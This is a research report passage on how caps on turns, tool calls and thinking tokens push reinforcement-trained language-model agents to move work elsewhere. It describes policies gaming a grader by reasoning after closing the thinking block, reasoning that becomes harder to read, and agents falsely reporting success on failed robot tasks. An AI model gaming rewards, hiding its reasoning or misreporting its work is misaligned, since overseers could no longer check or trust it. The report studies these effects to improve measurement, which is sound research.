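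In their comparison, the linear penalty had the lower regret, at 3.75 against 6.00. They adapted both rewards to a single policy with many budgets, so the result does not show which developer's method is better.

Like subtracting a length penalty from the reward, penalizing all resource use can encourage an agent to give up, especially on tasks it rarely solves. The low regret in Lamb and colleagues' tests suggests that this incentive did little harm there.

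Ye and colleagues trained a single model, rather than separate experts, to work at low or high effort, selected by a tag in the prompt. Near the reference budget, training penalizes each call 2.25 times as heavily under the low tag as under the high one. On GAIA, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 3.42 calls with the low tag and 4.44 with the high one, and its success rates were 39.8% and 43.8%. When both tags carried the same penalty in training, the success rates were only 1.4 points apart. The 27-billion-parameter model succeeded more often with the low tag, at 57.4% against 54.7%.

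Stating a budget in the prompt without training for it achieved little in Ye and colleagues' tests. With a stated budget, the smaller model made slightly more calls (8.50 against 8.26), and its success rate fell from 40.2% to 35.4%. *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), cited by Lamb and colleagues, found that raising a search agent's call budget does not by itself improve its results. According to the same paper, telling large models how much budget remains can help when the agent also has strategies for planning and checking.

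### When a larger budget changes nothing

Long and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if the reward penalises needless calls, raising the budget beyond the point where the best policy stops doesn't change its behaviour. Once an agent has found every necessary piece of evidence, another call earns no credit and is penalised. If that call also can't make a right answer more likely, the best policy answers immediately.

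The proof assumes that the grader judges each call separately, given the evidence still missing, and that each well-aimed call succeeds with a fixed probability, independently of earlier attempts. It also assumes that the policy chooses its actions based only on the question and the list of missing evidence, that more evidence never makes a right answer less likely, and that calls made after all the evidence has been found don't affect the answer.

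Under these assumptions, the probability of a trajectory falls exponentially with its length. If a question needs one piece of evidence and each call finds it with probability 0.7, the agent needs more than five calls 0.24% of the time and more than ten about 0.0006% of the time. The penalty on calls doesn't stop the agent from retrying after a failure. With Long and colleagues' settings, a successful retry adds 0.7 to the reward and every retry subtracts 0.1, so retrying is worthwhile whenever its chance of success exceeds one in seven.

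The pile-up is fixed when the reward meets two conditions. Raising the cap beyond the point where the policy stops must not increase the achievable reward, which means the cap's shadow price is zero there, and any further call must lower the reward. The policy then has no incentive to continue to the cap. A reward for right answers alone does not meet the second condition. When extra calls don't help but carry no penalty, a policy that stops and one that continues to the cap earn the same reward, and training can drift towards either.

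The result still depends on the list of evidence being correct. If the list omits something the agent needs, the reward penalizes useful calls, and the best policy may stop too early at every budget. Even if a larger budget makes no difference to the policy, the policy could still collapse to making no calls.

Long and colleagues tested the prediction by changing the limit on turns at test time. With limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns, their model made between 1.545 and 1.549 calls per question, and average accuracy stayed between 69.5% and 69.7%. These results are consistent with the proposition but are a weak test of it, because the model rarely came near even the lowest limit, and any policy with such short trajectories would have behaved much the same. The researchers did not train the model further under a higher limit or run the same test on the model trained with the answer-only reward.

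A reward can also be designed to make behaviour depend on the budget. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained a search agent on budgets of one to five searches and rewarded right answers partly by the share of the budget left unused. Before weighting, each search lowers this part of the reward by 0.2 with a budget of five and would lower it by 0.125 with a budget of eight. With a larger budget, the agent therefore has less reason to save searches, even on the same question. On one set of questions, its accuracy rose from about 40% with a budget of five to 42% with a budget of eight, which was not used in training.

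With a budget of six searches on another set of questions, the agent made about 1.1 per question, judging by its accuracy and its number of right answers per search. Search-R1, an agent trained without the reward for unspent budget, made about 1.8 and was slightly less accurate.

Using more when the budget allows is reasonable if the extra work helps. Lamb and colleagues' agents generally used more steps and tokens when their budgets rose, and they also solved more tasks. With budgets on API calls, their use depended mainly on task difficulty and changed little with the size of the budget.

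## Evidence that the pressure moves to something the cap does not count

When a cap limits only one of two quantities that raise the reward, training can still raise the reward by increasing the other. An agent with fewer turns can do more in each turn, as Lamb and colleagues' agents did by putting several calls into one step.

### Fewer turns, more calls in each turn

Suppose an agent researches a question over t turns and makes w calls per turn. Calls sent together can't use each other's results, so assume that four calls in one turn help only as much as two calls in separate turns. Let the reward be 1 − exp(−t√w/10) − 0.01tw, where the last term subtracts 0.01 for every call. The table gives the values of t and w that maximize the reward under three caps on turns.

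| Cap on turns | Turns used | Calls per turn | Total calls | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 | 1 | 23 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.43 |

Lowering the cap to five turns removes 18 turns but only three calls. With 23 turns, a second call in each turn would add 0.06 to the benefit and 0.23 to the cost. With five turns, it adds 0.11 to the benefit and 0.05 to the cost, so the cap itself makes extra calls worthwhile. This reward subtracts the true cost of each call, so neither a pile-up at the cap nor a shift from turns to calls proves that a reward is wrong.

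If the reward did not penalise calls, every extra call would raise the reward, and the agent would add calls until it met some other limit. If each call needed the result of the one before, sending calls together would not help, and a cap of five turns would amount to a cap of five calls. A cap therefore shifts work only to quantities that can substitute for the capped one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns a different trade-off, in which optimisation takes resources from attributes that the reward ignores.

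### Training with the thinking block closed

Reasoning models usually work through a problem in a thinking block, a stretch of text between an opening and a closing marker, before they write the visible answer. When a user turns thinking off in a Qwen3 model, the software ends the prompt with an empty, closed block, and the model goes straight to its answer. In effect, this caps the block at zero tokens.

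In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with thinking turned off. They used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. They tested the models in the same mode on 90 AIME problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and counted reflection words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which suggest that a model is checking or revising its work.

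| Parameters | Mean length before | Mean length after | Reflection words per answer before | Reflection words per answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2,500 | 4,700 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 billion | 3,000 | 6,300 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| 8 billion | 2,700 | 7,200 | 1.3 | 13.0 |

Training raised the largest model's accuracy from 17% to 43%. Before training, with thinking on, the same model scored 74%, and the three original models averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per answer. The trained models had therefore moved part of the way towards the thinking behaviour that the closed block was meant to switch off.

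Longer answers with more reflection words could also come from new problem-solving skills that merely resemble thinking. To test this, Zhu and colleagues intervened on the 8-billion-parameter model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They first ran the original model on the same answers twice, once after an open thinking block and once after a closed one. They used the differences in activations to identify eight directions at each layer that distinguish the two modes.

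The trained model then wrote new answers while the original model read the same tokens. At every layer except the last, the software replaced only the trained model's activations along those eight directions with the original model's. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9% in this test, so the replacement removed 75% of the gain. It should have done little harm if the gain had come from skills unrelated to thinking mode. Mean length also fell from 7,000 tokens to 4,200, and reflection words fell from 13.0 to 3.9 per answer.

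Replacing activations along eight random directions had no measurable effect, and replacing them along the eight directions in which they varied most removed 22% of the gain. The reverse replacement, from the trained model into the original, raised the original's accuracy to 30.0%, which reproduced half of the gain. Each condition had only 180 answers, so each accuracy is uncertain by three or four percentage points, and the true share removed could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

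Zhu and colleagues also multiplied the changes that training had made to the model's weights by several factors. When they tripled the changes, accuracy reached 72%, close to the original model's score with thinking on. About half of the answers contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although no block was open. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 answers with thinking off. Across all the factors tried, the marker typically came 91% of the way through the answer, compared with 92% when the original model was thinking normally. The modified models had evidently written a full thinking section, followed by a final answer, in the space meant for the answer alone.

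The reward had no term for thinking, but Zhu and colleagues found that right answers looked slightly more like the model's own thinking than wrong answers to the same question did. GRPO amplifies such differences, and a single update computed from these answers moved the activations towards thinking mode. When the researchers shuffled the advantages within each group, the update moved the activations slightly away from it.

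### Why the result counts as relocation

Zhu and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or brings out old ones. They do not present their work as a study of caps, but their result meets this report's definition of relocation. The reasoning block stayed empty, and reasoning that would normally go there appeared in the visible answer, where the block's limit did not count it. Accuracy more than doubled, so the text that moved was mostly useful, and the pressure was toward reasoning rather than padding.

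The visible answer also had a cap during training. For the largest model the cap was 8,000 tokens, and up to 14% of rollouts reached it late in training. For the two smaller models it was 16,000 tokens, and at most 3% of rollouts reached it. Reasoning that had moved into the visible answer had begun to reach the answer's cap too. In the activation test, where the limit was 32,768 tokens, every answer finished.

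The experiment lacks a comparison run with the block open, so it can't show how much of the growth in length came from closing the block. GRPO also lengthens the answers of models that have no thinking block. This growth is weak evidence on its own, so the case for relocation depends mainly on the activation test and the stray closing markers.

### Reasoning that leaks before any reward

Some reasoning appears in the visible answer even without reinforcement learning to push it there. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge answers from released Qwen3 models with thinking turned off. The judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them. This range probably overstates leakage, because the judge counted any step-by-step reasoning outside the thinking block, which could include an ordinary worked solution.

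Their training comparison is more informative. They trained one copy of a Qwen2.5 model to imitate only ordinary solutions, and another to imitate a mixture of ordinary solutions and long reasoning. On MATH500 with thinking off, the first copy averaged 430 tokens and solved 53.1% of problems. The second averaged 2,971 tokens and solved 77.4%, with thousands of reflection words across its answers. This training used no reward, so the second copy had carried over the reflection from its long-reasoning examples.

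This leakage can also be partly prevented. Wang and colleagues trained a model on long reasoning first and then on the mixture, using more direct answers and different questions for the two modes. With thinking off, this cut the mean response length on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 without lowering accuracy.

Reinforcement learning may still make it harder to stop a model from reasoning. According to a survey by Zhu and Li (2025), *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, models trained with it often keep reasoning when told to skip to the answer, while models trained by imitation comply. Wang and colleagues' second copy shows that imitation doesn't guarantee compliance. To measure how much reasoning moves into the visible answer during training, researchers therefore need to know how much was there before.

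### A bonus for skipping the block

A reward for leaving the thinking block empty can push reasoning elsewhere, just as a cap can. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, studied training that lets a model choose whether to think. A right answer earned 1 with thinking and 2 without, and a wrong answer earned 0 with thinking and −1 without. The grader checked only the first token to decide whether the model had used thinking. If that token closed the block, the answer counted as written without thinking, whatever followed.

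Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time when it reasons at length and 30% of the time when it answers directly. Its average reward is 0.6 if it reasons inside the block, −0.1 if it answers directly, and 0.8 if it closes the block and then reasons at length. The policy therefore does best by reasoning outside the block intended for reasoning.

In Gan and colleagues' run with this reward, the share of supposedly direct answers that contained words such as "Wait" rose from 3.9% at step 100 to 17.9% at step 300 and 94.2% at step 500. They also tested a model that another team had trained with a similar bonus. On AIME 2024, its answers averaged 10,845 tokens without thinking, almost as many as the 11,976 with thinking.

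To remedy this, Gan and colleagues limit the second channel too, with a different limit for each problem. When the model thinks in the block, it then writes a short solution. For each problem, they average the length of these solutions across rollouts and allow a direct answer up to twice that many tokens. A longer direct answer receives a reward of −2, even if it is correct. A single limit for all problems works less well, because a limit high enough for a direct answer to a hard problem leaves room for hidden reasoning on an easy one.

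This second limit stopped the reasoning from moving out of the block. At step 500, only 5.1% of direct answers contained the telltale words. The trained model gave direct answers to only 1.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, so on hard problems the reasoning had mostly gone back into the block. Across five sets of problems, the model still used on average less than half as many tokens as the model it started from, and its average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%.

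### What counts as one call

How much work a policy can do within its budget depends on the unit the budget counts. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well general-purpose models control a simulated two-armed robot. An agent may call one robot function at a time or submit a Python program that calls many of them, and either option uses one call from its budget. A program that moves an arm ten times and checks for contact after each move therefore counts the same as a single request for the arm's position.

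Lyu and colleagues add a second budget to the cap on calls, measured in simulated seconds, that includes every movement made inside a program. An agent has 28 calls and 60 seconds to press a bell. The time budget covers much of the physical work that the cap on calls misses, but it does not limit computation, so an agent could still put any number of geometric calculations into one call.

The four most successful of the nine set-ups submitted 85.6% to 92.6% of their calls as programs, while the other five submitted 15.6% to 35.2%. The test used finished models, so it does not show that training under a budget taught any of them to bundle their work. Better models may also just write better programs. Still, under the rule, two agents with equal call counts can have done very different amounts of work.

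Cost can also differ between set-ups that a limit on calls would treat as nearly equal. Lyu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 with two sets of control software. It made 36.1 calls per attempt with one and 37.1 with the other, and the share submitted as programs was almost identical. But they estimate that the second set-up cost 28% more at the same token prices.

### Shorter reasoning that is harder to read

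A token cap does not limit how much each token conveys. A policy under pressure to be brief could use fewer tokens by skipping steps or developing a shorthand, which would make its reasoning harder for people to follow and to check for mistakes or harmful intentions.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examines 14 models and finds that three of them, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning but still gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was easier to read.

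These models differ in size, data and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length pressure. Pressure to be brief is also unlikely to explain QwQ's unreadable passages, because the model averaged almost 9,000 tokens per problem in Hou and colleagues' tests before they shortened its answers.

Experiments that shorten reasoning do not show whether the pressure moves to something the cap does not count. One of *DLER*'s models kept its accuracy on AIME with a quarter of the tokens, but it may have either dropped padding or packed more reasoning into each token, and length and accuracy cannot distinguish the two. A direct test would train the same model with and without a length penalty, then check how well a person or a second model could follow each version's reasoning. Xie and colleagues' model is an extreme case because it compresses several reasoning steps into one internal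 vector. Its visible reasoning can shrink even if it takes just as many steps, and readers have no text to inspect for the steps it compresses.

### Comments, tool arguments and early stopping

If its thinking block were limited, a policy could also reason in code comments or in the text it passes to a tool. The leakage studies above provide no evidence about either, because their models answered questions without tools.

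Agents that track their remaining budget might instead save tokens by stopping early and presenting unfinished work as complete. In Lyu and colleagues' test, agents state whether they succeeded and a hidden check determines whether they did, so false reports of success can be counted. Claude Opus 5 wrongly reported success in 13 of its 38 failed attempts with one set of control software and 11 of 41 with the other. GPT-6 Astra did so in 3 of 20. The agents may have misjudged the camera images, so these reports do not show that the budget caused early stopping. Comparing the same tasks under tight and generous budgets would test whether it did.

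### When relocation is welcome

Whether this shift in pressure is a problem depends on why the designers set the cap. Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and makes ten independent calls that each return 500 tokens. If it makes one call per turn and then answers, it reads a total of 137,500 tokens, because it rereads everything on every turn. If it makes all ten calls in one turn, it reads 25,000. A cap on turns that leads to batching is therefore useful if the aim was to save computation or time. If the aim was to reduce the load on a search service, the cap doesn't help, because the service still receives ten calls. Batching also works poorly when the calls depend on each other.

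Whether thinking leakage is a problem also depends on what the user wants. With thinking off, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote about 16,000 tokens per right answer before training and about 17,000 afterwards. With thinking on, the figure was above 20,000. The change helps a user who mainly wants right answers, but a user who turned thinking off to get short, quick replies now waits for answers almost three times as long, so the setting no longer serves that user's purpose.

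### What to log beside the capped quantity

The useful measurements depend on what the cap counts.

| Capped quantity | Where the work could go | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | More calls or more text in each turn | Calls and tokens per turn |
| Tool calls | Programs that bundle operations, several queries in one call | Operations executed, queries sent, length of tool arguments and results |
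| Tokens in the thinking block | The visible answer, code comments, tool arguments | Tokens in each place separately |
| All output tokens | Denser text, unfinished work, extra tool calls | Readability to a second reader, share of the task completed, tool calls |

Under any cap, engineers should also log total cost, waiting time and the quality of the result, since these are usually what the cap was meant to control or protect. They need the same measurements on the same tasks from before the cap. Zhu and Li describe another useful measure, the share of an answer's tokens the model had written when it first reached the correct result. A low share means most of the text came after the problem was solved, whichever part of the output it appears in.

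Reflection words are easy to count, but the count alone is an unreliable measure of reasoning. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with thinking off wrote only 24 reflection words across all its answers, yet the judge found reasoning in 98% of those answers. The count can also be misleadingly high. When Zhu and colleagues shifted their original model's activations partway towards thinking mode, it wrote about as many reflection words as the trained model, but its accuracy was 29%, compared with 43% for the trained model.
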